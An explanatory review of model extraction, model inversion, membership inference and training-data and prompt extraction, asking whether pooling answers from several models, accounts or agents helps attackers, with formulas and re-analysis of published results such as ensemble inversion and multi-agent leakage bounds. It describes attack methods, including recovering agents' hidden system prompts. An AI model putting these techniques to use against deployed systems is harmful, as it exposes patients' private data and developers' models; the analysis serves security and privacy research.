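# Model extraction and inversion attacks that pool the responses of several agents

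## What are model extraction and inversion, and what do several agents change?

Model extraction and model inversion are attacks on machine-learning models. In model extraction, an attacker uses a model's answers to copy its behaviour or recover hidden details, such as its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) or its configuration. In model inversion, an attacker uses a model's outputs or gradients to reconstruct features or typical examples of its training data. Extraction mostly hurts whoever paid to build the model, while inversion hurts the people whose records were used to train it. Most research assumes that one attacker queries one model, but an attacker may also query several related models, query a system in which several models work together, or use many accounts to query the same model. In each case the attacker can pool the responses in a single analysis, but it isn't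 obvious how much that helps.

Inversion came before extraction, in *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* (2014). Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues studied a model that recommends doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, from a patient's genes, age and medical background. They ran it backwards, predicting the genes from the dose and the background. A year later, in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart recovered recognisable faces from a face-recognition model, starting with only a person's name. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) introduced extraction through prediction interfaces, the paid online services that let customers query a model without downloading it, in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*. Their targets were models they had trained in their own accounts on Amazon and BigML. They copied one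 Amazon model with 650 queries in 70 seconds, and the copy matched the original on every input they tried.

### Five attacks on one clinic

Suppose a clinic trains a diagnostic model on its patients' records and sells access to other practices. A doctor types in a patient's age, symptoms and test results, and the model returns a probability for each disease it covers and a few sentences of explanation. Anyone who signs up as a customer could try five attacks.

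| Attack | What the attacker wants | What the attacker sees | What the attacker ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model extraction | The model itself | Answers about many invented patients | A copy that diagnoses much as the original does, or some of its hidden details |
| Model inversion | What the patients behind the model are like | Probabilities, sometimes also the model's parameters | One patient's missing attribute, or a typical patient with a given disease |
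| Membership inference | To know whether a certain record was in the training set | Probabilities for that record | A yes or no, with some rate of error |
| Training-data extraction | The records themselves | Generated text | Passages from patients' notes, word for word |
| Prompt extraction | The clinic's hidden instructions | Generated text | The instructions, or something close to them |

To copy the model, an attacker usually trains a student model on the answers. The general name for training one model on another's outputs is distillation, and it can happen with or without the owner's permission. For very simple models even the training is unnecessary. Say the clinic's model covers a single disease and is a logistic regression, which multiplies each of *d* inputs by a weight, adds a constant β and squeezes the total into a probability *p*. Then

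$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_dx_d + \beta$$

Every answer gives the attacker one linear equation in *d* + 1 unknowns. So, as Tramèr and colleagues showed, *d* + 1 queries on random inputs will very probably reveal the whole model. For a model with twenty input features, that is twenty-one queries.

Neural networks are much harder to extract. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) point out that an attacker can't determine a typical network's exact parameters from its answers, because many different sets of parameters behave identically. For example, doubling everything that goes into a neuron and halving the weights coming out changes no output. An attacker can at best recover a functionally equivalent model, which gives the same output on every input. Jagielski and colleagues prove that for some networks even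 this takes a number of queries exponential in the network's width. That is a worst case, but they also recover the weights of two-layer networks directly, up to this kind of equivalence. Most attackers settle for a student that is close enough.

How inversion works depends on what the attacker already knows. In the warfarin study, the attacker knew a patient's background and stable dose and lacked only a genetic marker. Fredrikson and colleagues ran every possible value of the marker through the model and weighted each one by how well the predicted dose matched the real one and by how common the value is in the population. They guessed the value with the most weight and were right up to 58% of the time, compared with 36% without the model. A face image has too many possible pixel values to try them all, so in 2015 Fredrikson and colleagues repeatedly changed an image's pixels in whichever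 direction raised the model's confidence in the chosen name.

That second procedure produces a typical example of a class. The result resembles a portrait if the class is one person, but is more like a blend of patients if the class is "type 2 diabetes". The taxonomy of attacks from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes inversion as producing something similar to the training data without directly reconstructing it.

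It is debatable how far the warfarin result is a leak at all. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, argue that a model which captures a true link between genes and a disease lets people draw inferences about everyone, including those who never shared their data. A developer can't prevent that and still have a model that generalises. The warfarin numbers fit this view fairly well. Fredrikson and colleagues found inversion only about 4% more accurate for patients in the training set than for other patients, so most of the attacker's gain was general medical knowledge.

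Membership inference tests whether a particular record was in a model's training data. For example, an attacker who already has a patient's complete record may want to know whether a clinic trained its model on it. Shokri and colleagues built "shadow models", imitations of the target trained on data they controlled, to learn how a model's probabilities differ between records it was trained on and other records. They then trained another model to detect the difference. On Texas hospital discharge records, it was over 70% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. Membership alone can reveal a patient's diagnosis if the clinic trained its model only on patients with a certain disease.

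Because the clinic's model writes explanations, it may also have memorised some patients' notes word for word, and training-data extraction gets it to reproduce them. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, a 2020 paper on OpenAI's early language model GPT-2, is the starting point for much of this work. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) reports extracting more than 10,000 distinct memorised passages from ChatGPT with $200 worth of queries. In the usual set-up, described in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), researchers give the model the first 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) of a 100-token training passage and compare its continuation with the other 50.

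Prompt extraction instead targets the system prompt, the hidden standing instructions that define the model's role and limits. The developer usually places it ahead of whatever the user types. The clinic's prompt might list which guidelines to follow and when to refer a patient to a specialist, none of which needs to come from patients' data or the model's training. NIST treats the theft of a system prompt as an attack in its own right because developers put work into the wording and it may matter for security.

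In *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, Wang and Luan (2026) classify model inversion, membership inference and training-data extraction as model-to-data attacks, and model extraction as a model-to-model attack. They also note that a successful extraction can enable the model-to-data attacks, because the attacker has full access to the copy.

### Access, budgets and scores

With black-box access, an attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. White-box access also lets the attacker see the parameters or compute gradients through the model. (A gradient shows how a slight change in an input or a parameter would change a result.) *Deep Learning Model Inversion Attacks and Defenses* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that uses gradients. An attacker who obtains the gradient that a real record produced in training can invent a record, compute its gradient, and keep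 adjusting the record until the two gradients match. The clinic's ordinary customers couldn't do this, so white-box results are weak evidence about what they could achieve.

Black-box access also varies in how much it reveals. Full probabilities reveal much more than a label alone, such as a diagnosis. Tramèr and colleagues needed up to 100 times as many queries to extract some types of model when the service returned only the label.

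Queries cost money, and providers cap them. *Model Extraction*, a short briefing from the US research organisation RAND, rates extraction as relatively easy where a provider has no access controls or query limits. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, therefore give the attacker a query budget, the total number of queries the attacker may send. When the attacker uses several agents or accounts, the fair count is the total across all of them. If ten accounts with 1,000 queries each do better than one account with 1,000, the comparison shows only that 10,000 queries beat 1,000. *Extracting Cloud-based Model with Prior Knowledge* (2023) defines success as producing, within *q* queries, a student that agrees with the target on at least a share *t* of the test inputs.

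Agreement with the target, which the literature calls fidelity, is the share of inputs on which the student *f̂* and the target *f* give the same answer:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[\hat f(x_i)=f(x_i)\right]$$

The bracketed term counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Accuracy on a task is the share of inputs on which the student is right. Agreement and accuracy can differ. Suppose the clinic's model correctly diagnoses 90 of 100 test patients. A student that repeats all of its answers, mistakes included, scores 100% on agreement and 90% on accuracy, while a student that diagnoses every patient correctly scores the reverse. Jagielski and colleagues explain that someone who wants a product to sell cares about accuracy, whereas someone who wants to rehearse further attacks on the copy needs agreement. Agreement also depends on the test inputs, since a student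 may match the target on ordinary patients but not on strange ones. Tramèr and colleagues therefore measured it on both realistic and random inputs.

Attack success rate is the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal, so it is hard to interpret without knowing how the researchers defined that goal. Fredrikson and colleagues tested their reconstructed faces by asking paid online workers to pick the right person out of a line-up. The workers chose correctly more than 80% of the time for one of the three models, and less often for the other two. Later inversion studies commonly measure success with a separately trained classifier.

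A different test measures how similar a reconstruction is to the model's real training records. A reconstructed face could pass the line-up and still be a poor match for every photograph in the training set.

### Agents and systems of agents

An agent is a model with a role, instructions and often tools, which acts or answers on its own. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, adds that an agent keeps track of its state between turns and can change its environment through tools or messages to other agents. An agent runs in a loop in which the model's output triggers an action, such as a database search, and the result goes back into the model's context (the text it uses to produce its next output).

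A multi-agent system consists of several agents that pass messages to one another to complete a task. The clinic could replace its single model with four agents: an intake agent that reads the doctor's question, a records agent that looks up the patient, a pharmacy agent that checks for drug interactions, and a writing agent that composes the reply. Each agent has its own system prompt, and the doctor sees only the final reply. The system's topology is the graph of which agents send messages to which others. Here, the intake agent sends messages to the records and pharmacy agents, and both of those send messages to the writing agent.

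Chu treats coordination between agents as a separate layer that attackers can target, partly because actions that are each authorised can cause harm in combination. This is a minority subject even in research on agent security, with 26 of the 116 papers in the survey covering attacks on multi-agent systems or the wider ecosystem around them.

### Three settings behind one phrase

"Multi-agent responses" can refer to three quite different situations, and a finding in one doesn't automatically carry over to the others.

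Several targets may share training data. Suppose the clinic and two nearby hospitals each train a diagnostic model, and many patients have attended all three. An attacker who queries all three models can search for a patient record that fits all their answers. The models never exchange messages, and they are agents only in a loose sense. The training data is at risk here, and the relevant attacks are inversion and membership inference.

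The attacker may instead use many accounts, or a group of attacking agents, to question the clinic's one model. In this case the secret is usually the model's behaviour, as in large distillation campaigns, though attacking agents can also search for text that the model has memorised.

The clinic's team of four agents is an example of a system with many agents and one visible output. Its secrets include the agents' system prompts, tools and topology, which an attack called MASLeak tries to recover, and any private facts the agents hold. Another example is a panel of models that votes on a diagnosis and shows only the winning diagnosis, so the individual votes are the secret.

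Stealing those private facts is not inversion, because they come from the agent's context or memory rather than the model's training data. When the records agent fetches a patient's file, the file sits in its context, or perhaps in its memory, the store it keeps between conversations. NIST also lists information about a model's training data separately from the knowledge base that a system consults while it runs. Fetching the file changes none of the model's parameters, and the clinic can later delete it from memory, whereas removing a record's influence from a trained model means retraining it or approximating the effect. Training data and fetched files also need different protections. Differential privacy is a guarantee, measured by a number called epsilon, that limits how much one person's data can change what a system outputs, and developers of models usually apply it during training.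 Even if the clinic trained its model under a very strict epsilon, the records agent could still pass a patient's file to the wrong doctor.

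## Why might several answers reveal more than one, and when do they not?

Catalogues of threats to AI agents often include the claim that extraction and inversion get easier when there are more agents to question. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026), a response to a NIST request for information, lists 193 risks, including several of this kind. According to the paper, agents trained together behave in matching ways, and an attacker can correlate those patterns to learn about the training data. It also states that a replay buffer, which stores past experience for agents to learn from, leaks every agent's data if all of them share it. Two other listed risks are that agents pursuing a shared reward reveal it sooner, because an attacker has more behaviour to watch, and that when several agents search the same document index, each gives the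 attacker an independent view of it.

Any of the four claims above could be true, but the list isn't evidence for them, because its entries are hypotheses and Nguyen and colleagues measure no gain for any of the four. They compiled a technical description of agent systems, thousands of pages long, and had a generative model look for threats in it. A certified professional in agentic AI then reviewed the resulting candidates, about 1,700 of them, for plausibility. The prompts required the model to explain how each threat differs from the risks of a single agent, so it would tend to supply a difference whether or not one exists.

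Other surveys make similar claims. Chu writes that inversion becomes a greater threat when agents expose a model's outputs through external interfaces. *Large Language Model Agent* (2025) calls the risks from memorised data particularly severe in multi-agent systems. There is also no standard way to check these claims. In *Agents That Know Too Much*, Lahjouji and Colaco (2026) found no benchmark that follows an agent under one privacy policy across all the places where it handles data. But some fairly old theory shows when such claims could hold.

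### What a further answer can add

Mutual information measures, in bits, how much an answer *A* reduces an attacker's uncertainty about a secret *S*. One bit settles a yes-or-no question if both answers were equally likely. For *m* answers, the chain rule splits the total into steps:

$$I(S;A_1,\dots,A_m)=I(S;A_1)+I(S;A_2\mid A_1)+\dots+I(S;A_m\mid A_1,\dots,A_{m-1})$$

Each term measures only what an answer adds to the earlier ones. Suppose the clinic runs two copies of its diagnostic model, and the model always gives the same output for the same input. An attacker who has one copy's answer already knows the other's, so the second term is zero, and the same holds for any further copies. If the model chooses its words partly at random, the attacker learns exactly as much from asking a second copy as from asking the first again. In both cases, the attacker can learn as much by sending more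 queries to one copy as by spreading them across several.

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, use the chain rule to find how many queries an attack on a language model must take. If no answer can add more than *I* bits to what the attacker already knows, *N* answers reveal at most *N* × *I* bits. To identify one of *K* equally likely secrets with an error rate of at most η, the attacker therefore needs

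$$N \ge \frac{(1-\eta)\log_2 K-1}{I}$$

An attacker needs at least 899 answers to recover a 1,000-bit secret with a 10% error rate if each answer reveals one bit. This number is the same whether the answers come from one agent or fifty. Extra agents lower it only if their answers reveal more than the first agent's.

A second answer usually reveals less than the first. Krause and Guestrin (2012), in *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models*, studied where to put temperature sensors in a building. They proved that further readings bring diminishing returns if the readings are independent once the true temperatures are fixed. They also gave a counterexample for when that condition fails: if two fair coins are tossed and the secret is whether they match, seeing one coin reveals nothing about the secret, but seeing both reveals it completely.

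The clinic could leak private data in much the same way. One agent might report that 212 patients have HIV, and another that 211 do, not counting Alice. Neither total reveals much about Alice, but the difference between them shows that she has HIV. This is compositional leakage, in which someone learns a private fact by combining answers that are each harmless alone. It is the best theoretical support for the catalogues' claims, because the answers together reveal more than the sum of what each reveals separately.

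Asif and Amiri (2026) argue in *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* that leakage can grow exponentially along a chain of agents. In their set-up, each agent holds its own secret and passes its output to the next, and the attacker sees only the last output. They prove that if each agent's output reveals at most *b* bits about that agent's own secret, the last output reveals at most (2^*N* − 1)*b* bits about all *N* secrets together, or 31*b* bits for five agents.

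This is an upper limit, and a much looser one than it needs to be. Asif and Amiri assume that the secrets are independent and that each agent learns about earlier secrets only through the message it receives. With the public inputs held fixed, the last agent's output then can't carry more about the earlier secrets than that message did. Writing *L_N* for the total leakage from a chain of *N* agents, this gives

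$$L_N \le b + L_{N-1}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad L_N \le Nb$$

For five agents the limit is 5*b*. The paper's measurements look more additive than exponential. With LLaMA-7B agents answering medical exam questions, average leakage was 0.49 for two agents, 0.70 for three, 0.90 for four and 1.05 for five. Leakage roughly doubled, while the limit the paper proves grows tenfold. Longer chains did leak more, but calling this exponential amplification goes too far.

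The step from *L_N* to *L_{N−1}* relies on the data processing inequality, which states that processing a message can't add information about its source. Ma, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Trusted AI in Multi-agent Systems*, apply it to federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model and send only model updates to a server. The updates can't contain more information than the raw data, but Ma and colleagues warn that an attacker may still be able to reconstruct the data approximately. A limit of this sort can therefore be correct without protecting the data.

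### Averaging answers that share their mistakes

Sometimes the attacker already has an answer about the secret and wants a more accurate one. Say several hospitals' models each yield an estimate of Alice's blood pressure, and each estimate is off by a random error with variance *s*². If the errors are independent, averaging *m* estimates cuts the variance to *s*²/*m*. If every pair of errors has correlation *r*, the variance of the average is

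$$s^2\left(r+\frac{1-r}{m}\right)$$

The second part shrinks as *m* grows, but the first part doesn't because it comes from mistakes the models share. Dividing *s*² by this variance gives the number of independent answers that would produce the same variance, *m*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*). *Hidden Clones* (2026), on ensembles of vision-language models, uses this formula for votes and credits it to Kish (1965).

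With *r* = 0.5, averaging the answers of four agents leaves a variance of 0.625*s*², which is equivalent to averaging 1.6 independent answers. No number of agents is equivalent to more than 1/*r* independent ones, which here is 2.

| Agents | Worth at *r* = 0.1 | Worth at *r* = 0.5 | Worth at *r* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 3.1 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
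| Upper limit | 10 | 2 | 1.1 |

A correlation of 0.5 is realistic for language models. Studies of panels of model judges have measured how often the judges err together. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.39, which makes nine judges worth about 2.2 independent ones and means that no number of judges would be worth more than about 2.6. The last four judges together added only 0.22 of a vote. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which covers product labelling for online shops, 21 judges were worth about 2.6 independent ones. The correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) finds that 32 models supplied only about two independent votes on whether a judgment was wrong.

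These measurements are of errors in judging, and errors in an attack may be more or less correlated. Still, they suggest that an attacker should prioritize finding different models over finding more of them. In the study of 32 judges, panels became more accurate and more independent when weaker models replaced some of the strongest, because the strongest largely duplicated one another.

This is evidence against the claim about agents trained together. Shared training tends to make their mistakes alike, so pooling their answers helps less. An attacker who averages answers wants agents that hold the same secret but otherwise have as little in common as possible. Shared mistakes can, however, help an attacker who subtracts answers. If two answers contain the same error and only one depends on Alice's record, subtracting one from the other removes the error and leaves Alice's contribution.

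### Privacy guarantees that add up

Mutual information describes what an attacker learns on average, which may be little comfort to the one patient whose record leaks. Differential privacy limits the worst case for each person. Hartmann, Bindschaedler and West (2022), in *On the Choice of Databases in Differential Privacy Composition*, set out the definition. A randomised procedure *M* satisfies it at level ε if, for any two databases *x* and *x′* that differ by the presence of one record, and for any set *O* of possible outputs,

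$$\Pr[M(x)\in O]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(x')\in O]$$

If several releases use the same people's data, their ε values add up, so *m* releases at ε give at most *m*ε in total. Suppose three hospitals each train a model at ε = 1, and an attacker wants to know whether Alice's record is in all three training sets or in none. One model can raise the attacker's odds by a factor of at most *e* (about 2.7), and three models together by at most *e*³ (about 20). A real attack may raise the odds by much less.

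Simple addition overestimates the total privacy loss when there are many releases. Under a result called advanced composition, the total grows roughly with the square root of the number of releases, provided ε is small and one accepts a small extra probability of failure. For 100 releases at ε = 0.1, addition gives a total of 10, while advanced composition gives about 5.9 with an extra failure probability of 1 in 100,000.

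Privacy losses don't add up when the datasets are disjoint. If no patient has attended more than one of the three hospitals, each person's data affects only one model, and the guarantee for all three together is still ε = 1. Hartmann and colleagues describe an intermediate case, in which a government agency publishes a score for every hospital in the country, based on a year's overnight patients. Nobody can stay overnight in more than 365 hospitals in a year, so even with 1,000 hospitals the total needs to cover only 365 releases.

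The rule for disjoint datasets depends on how one defines a change to the data. *Data Analytics with Differential Privacy* (2023) points out that it fails under "bounded" differential privacy, which compares databases of the same size. Moving Alice's record from one hospital's data to another's leaves the overall size unchanged but alters both datasets, so the move can affect both releases.

A model that the clinic has trained with differential privacy counts as one release, however many people query it, because nothing computed from the model alone can weaken the guarantee. Its ε stays the same whether four agents run on it or a thousand accounts query it. In private voting, by contrast, the system adds new noise to each answer, and every answer counts as a release.

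### Two hospitals and one patient

Older methods of anonymising data have no such rule, and combining two releases can defeat them. Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008), in *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy*, studied *k*-anonymity, under which a publisher blurs details such as age and postcode until each person looks the same as at least *k* − 1 others, but leaves diagnoses exact. In their example, two hospitals in one city each publish such a table without consulting the other. Alice's employer knows her age, her postcode and that she has visited both hospitals. Four records in the first table could be hers, and six in the second. AIDS is the only diagnosis that appears in both groups, so the employer can infer that Alice has it.

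Ganta and colleagues tried this on two census databases, treating occupation as the secret. From each database they drew two samples with 5,000 people in common, anonymised the samples separately with *k* = 5, and intersected the two lists of possible occupations for each shared person. This revealed the exact occupation of about 12% of the shared people in the Adult database, which has 14 occupations, and about 60% in IPUMS, which has 247. It narrowed the list to four occupations or fewer for over 60% of the shared people in Adult and around 95% in IPUMS. Two stricter versions of *k*-anonymity also leaked considerably.

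Going from two to four releases exposed many more people when *k* was small, but made no significant difference when *k* was large. Large groups contain so many occupations that intersecting them hardly shortens the list of possible ones. The experiments assume that the attacker can always find a person's group, but for one anonymisation method, a simple guess was right only about 70% of the time.

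### Conditions for a real gain

Alice's employer succeeded because both tables contained her record, so both lists included her diagnosis, and because the wrong diagnoses differed between the lists. A second table with the same people in the same groups would have ruled nothing out. The employer also had to know which group was hers in each table to have two lists to compare.

Pooling answers from several models helps an attacker only if the models' secrets overlap, their errors differ, and the answers can be lined up. The shared buffer in Nguyen and colleagues' catalogue provides the overlap, but a second agent is useful only if it reveals something about the buffer that the first doesn't. Identically trained agents are likely to make similar errors. An attacker who inverts several models at once can try to meet all three conditions by searching for a single image that every model recognises,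 provided the models learned from overlapping data. Repeating one query to a private voting system is simpler because the votes stay the same, the noise changes each time, and the answers are already lined up.

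## Does attacking several models together reconstruct their training data better?

Wang and Kurz (2021), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Diverse ML Models by Ensemble Inversion*, tested an attack that searches for images that several models all assign to the same class. They use "ensemble" to mean any group of related models that an attacker has collected, whether or not the owners meant them to work together. Examples include successive releases of one product, or the face-recognition systems of several organisations that share some members. The attack did better on several models than on one in nearly every test. But the published gains also include the effects of other improvements, and later work casts doubt on the usual way of scoring reconstructions.

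### How ensemble inversion works

The attack trains a generator, a network that turns random numbers into images. The attacker picks a class *c*, such as the digit 7 or a particular person, and the generator produces an image *x*. The attacker runs *x* through all *m* target models, whose parameters stay fixed, and combines their outputs into a loss, a number that is lower for better images. The attacker then adjusts the generator to lower the loss and repeats this with new random numbers. Eventually the generator should produce images that every target assigns to *c*.

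Three parts of the loss depend on the targets. Let *p_i*(*k*|*x*) be the probability that model *i* gives to class *k*, and *a_i*(*k*|*x*) the raw score from which the model computes that probability. For one image, the three parts are

$$\mathcal L_{\text{class}}=-\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ln p_i(c\mid x),\qquad \mathcal L_{\text{OH}}=-\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ln \max_k p_i(k\mid x),\qquad \mathcal L_{\text{MR}}=-\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max_k a_i(k\mid x)$$

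The class loss is low when every model gives *c* a high probability. The one-hot loss rewards a confident answer, whatever the class, which discourages images that could pass for two people. The maximum-response loss rewards high raw scores. If the attacker has an auxiliary dataset of similar images, there is also a realism loss, which comes from a second network that learns to tell generated images from real ones. The total is

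$$\mathcal L_G=\frac{\alpha_1\mathcal L_{\text{OH}}+\alpha_2\mathcal L_{\text{MR}}+\beta_1\mathcal L_{\text{class}}}{m}+\beta_2\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}$$

where the attacker chooses the weights α and β, and β₂ is zero without auxiliary data.

Suppose two hospitals' models both recognise Alice. The first model gives image A a 0.99 probability of being Alice, but the second gives it only 0.05. Both models give image B a probability of 0.6. An attacker with only the first model would prefer image A. With both models, the total class loss is about 3.0 for image A and 1.0 for image B, so the attack moves towards image B.

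The attacker also has to know which output of one model corresponds to which output of another. Wang and Kurz solve this by sending the same inputs to both models and checking which outputs rise and fall together. They matched the outputs of two digit classifiers whose labels were in opposite orders, using only handwritten letters as inputs. They also correctly identified the ten people shared by two face classifiers that each recognized 20 people.

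Wang and Kurz propose farthest model sampling for an attacker who can attack only some of the available models. The method picks models that disagree with one another. They trained 200 digit classifiers, ran the same 10,000 noise images through each, and joined each classifier's answers into one list of 100,000 numbers. The distance between two lists measures how differently the two models behave. The method then builds a set by repeatedly adding the model farthest from those already in it. On average, sets chosen this way tended to beat random sets of the same size.

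They also attacked five pairs of classifiers at increasing distances and found that accuracy rose with distance. The amount of training data alone doesn't explain the rise, because each of the 200 classifiers had trained on a random 30,000 of the same 60,000 images, so every pair covered roughly the same number. This fits the earlier point that a second answer helps more when its errors are less correlated with those of the first.

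### How much of the gain comes from the extra models?

The main digit experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Wang and Kurz split its 60,000 training images into quarters and trained one classifier on each. To score the attack, they trained a separate classifier on MNIST's 10,000 test images and counted how often it classified a generated image as the intended digit. When they used auxiliary data, it consisted of handwritten letters. In some runs, they generated ten times as many images as they needed and kept the 10% with the highest raw scores.

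| Auxiliary data | Losses | Filtered | One model | Two models | Four models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Basic | No | 21.3% | 52.1% | 80.1% |
| None | With both new losses | No | 62.0% | 89.9% | 90.3% |
| None | With both new losses | Yes | 65.7% | 90.0% | 92.2% |
| Letters | Basic | No | 80.0% | 80.2% | 83.1% |
| Letters | Basic | Yes | 94.2% | 95.1% | 95.5% |
| Letters | With both new losses | No | 84.9% | 89.6% | 89.5% |
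| Letters | With both new losses | Yes | 85.7% | 95.1% | 97.9% |

("Basic" leaves out the one-hot and maximum-response losses.)

Extra models help much less when the attacker already knows what handwriting looks like. Going from one model to four raises accuracy by almost 59 points with the basic loss and no auxiliary data, but by only three points when the attacker has letters as auxiliary data.

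Wang and Kurz report an improvement of 70.9 points without auxiliary data, from 21.3% to 92.2%. This compares one model under the basic loss with four models under the new losses and filtering. Adding the extra models first accounts for 58.8 of those points. If the new losses are added first, they account for 40.7 points, and the extra models then add only 28.3. The 28.3 points are the better estimate of what pooling adds, because an attacker with a single model could use the new losses too. With letters, filtering alone raises the single-model result from 80.0% to 94.2%, higher than any unfiltered attack on two or four models.

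The face experiment has the same problem. Wang and Kurz trained five classifiers to recognise 100 people each, with ten people in common, and tried to reconstruct those ten. The attack's accuracy was 68.3% with one classifier and 89.4% with five. But the attack on one classifier didn't use the new losses, so it isn't clear how much of the 21-point difference comes from attacking five classifiers.

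The digit experiment is also hard to interpret because the four classifiers together were trained on four times as many images as one. Each was trained on a separate quarter of the images, so they share the ten digits but no training records. The experiment lacks an attack on one classifier trained on all 60,000 images. If that attack did as well as the attack on four classifiers, the gain would come from the extra data.

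Wang and Kurz avoided this problem by saving snapshots of one digit classifier at different points in its training and attacking them together. Accuracy was 89.8% with one snapshot, 93.2% with two and 95.0% with four. Because the snapshots come from the same training run, this is the cleanest evidence that attacking several models helps, although the gain is only about five points.

Even when a gain clearly comes from attacking more models, the extra models may not leak anything new. In *Re-thinking Model Inversion Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks*, Nguyen, Chandrasegaran and colleagues (2023) attacked a face classifier together with three student models that they had trained to imitate it on public images. The students' only information about the private faces came from the target classifier, so by the data processing inequality they can't add any. Yet including them raised the accuracy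 of an existing attack, GMI, from 30.6% to 61.2%, and that of a stronger attack, KED-MI, from 80.5% to 84.7%.

Their explanation is that inversion overfits, because the search finds images that exploit quirks of one model's parameters and don't look much like the person. In a sample of 1,500 reconstructions, about 27% were classified as the intended person by the target model but not by a second classifier trained on the same private data. Students with other architectures have different quirks, so images that all the models classify as that person are more likely to show real features. When Nguyen and colleagues also gave KED-MI a better loss, most of the students' benefit disappeared, with accuracy at 92.5% without them and 92.9% with them. But *MIBench* (2024), a benchmark of inversion attacks, reports that three students raised the accuracy of another attack with a similar loss from 88.6%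 to 94.5%.

So part of what Wang and Kurz gained from four models may be available to an attacker who has only one. In principle, separate models can still reveal more if they use different features of the data. *On Reconstructing Training Data From Bayesian Posteriors and Trained Models* (Wynne, 2025) gives the example of a linear regression trained on the points (0, 0) and (1, 1), which produces the line *f*(*x*) = *x*. The points (1, 1) and (2, 2) produce the same line, so nobody can tell from the model which pair it was trained on. Wynne also considers an attacker who has many sets of parameters drawn from the same posterior, the distribution of parameters that fit the data. The information this attacker can recover still depends on which features of the data the model uses.

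To see how a different model could help, suppose the secret is two patients' ages. One model depends only on their sum, 100, and another only on the sum of their squares, 5,200. Many pairs of ages add up to 100, and several pairs have squares that add up to 5,200, including 40 and 60, 24 and 68, and 4 and 72. Only 40 and 60 meets both conditions, so an attacker can recover the ages from the two models together but not from two copies of either one.

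### Who could carry it out?

Ensemble inversion requires white-box access to every target, because the attacker has to compute gradients through all of them to train the generator. The maximum-response loss also uses raw scores that a prediction service may not return.

This is feasible for someone who has downloaded several releases of an app that contains the model, or for a participant in federated learning, who regularly receives updated versions of the shared model. Customers of the clinic and the nearby hospitals couldn't do it through the ordinary interface. They could train student models on the answers and invert those, but they would have to query each target, and the students would be imperfect copies.

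### Two attacking agents and one target

The attack in *Distributional Black-Box Model Inversion Attack with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Bao, Wei and colleagues, 2024) requires only black-box access. It has one target, so it doesn't pool responses from several models. Its two agents both belong to the attacker and are small networks that learn by trial and reward, not language models.

The attacker first trains a generator on public face images. A generator's input is a list of random numbers called a latent code, and earlier attacks look for a single code that produces the chosen person's face. Bao and colleagues instead look for a normal distribution of codes, so that the attacker can draw many codes from it and get several different images of the same person. One agent adjusts the distribution's mean and the other its variance. In each round, the first agent proposes a mean *μ_a*,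 and the attack moves part of the way towards it:

$$\mu_{t+1}=\alpha\mu_t+(1-\alpha)\mu_a$$

The second agent does the same for the variance. The value of α starts small and grows, so the search makes large moves at first and finer ones later. The attacker then draws codes, generates images and sends them to the target. The reward rises with the probability the target gives the chosen person. Each agent's reward also includes a score for an image that reflects only its own change, so it can learn which of its moves helped. Images that don't match the person incur a penalty.

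Bao and colleagues compared the attack with KED-MI, which has white-box access; MIRROR, which searches for a code with a genetic algorithm; BREP-MI, which uses only the target's labels; and RLB-MI, which uses a single reinforcement-learning agent. CelebA, FaceScrub and PubFig83 are collections of celebrity photographs, and FFHQ is a separate collection of faces.

| Private data and target model | KED-MI | MIRROR | BREP-MI | RLB-MI | Two agents |
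|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, VGG16 | 68.4% | 45.2% | 56.2% | 64.2% | 85.8% |
| CelebA, FaceNet64 | 76.6% | 52.8% | 73.4% | 80.4% | 91.6% |
| CelebA, ResNet-152 | 82.6% | 64.0% | 75.4% | 81.2% | 89.8% |
| FaceScrub, FaceNet64 | 35.5% | 32.5% | 30.5% | 42.0% | 37.5% |
| PubFig83, FaceNet64 | 38.0% | 30.0% | 40.0% | 40.0% | 56.0% |
| CelebA, FaceNet64, generator trained on FFHQ | 40.8% | 28.6% | 39.8% | 40.2% | 53.2% |

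The two-agent attack does better than RLB-MI everywhere except on FaceScrub, but these results don't show that two agents are better than one, because RLB-MI searches for a code and the new attack searches for a distribution. Bao and colleagues also tried other ways of training the pair. On the VGG16 target, two agents that learned independently scored only 34.1%, far below the single agent in RLB-MI, and two that worked towards one combined value scored 46.2%. The version that reached 85.8% lets each agent take the other's behaviour into account as it learns. Adding a second agent clearly doesn't help by itself. Testing one agent that adjusts both the mean and the variance would settle whether two agents are better than one.

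The attack probably also needs many queries. Bao and colleagues train the agents for 40,000 episodes but don't report the total number of queries. If each episode is one round of their published algorithm, which scores four different images, the attack uses about 160,000 queries for each person.

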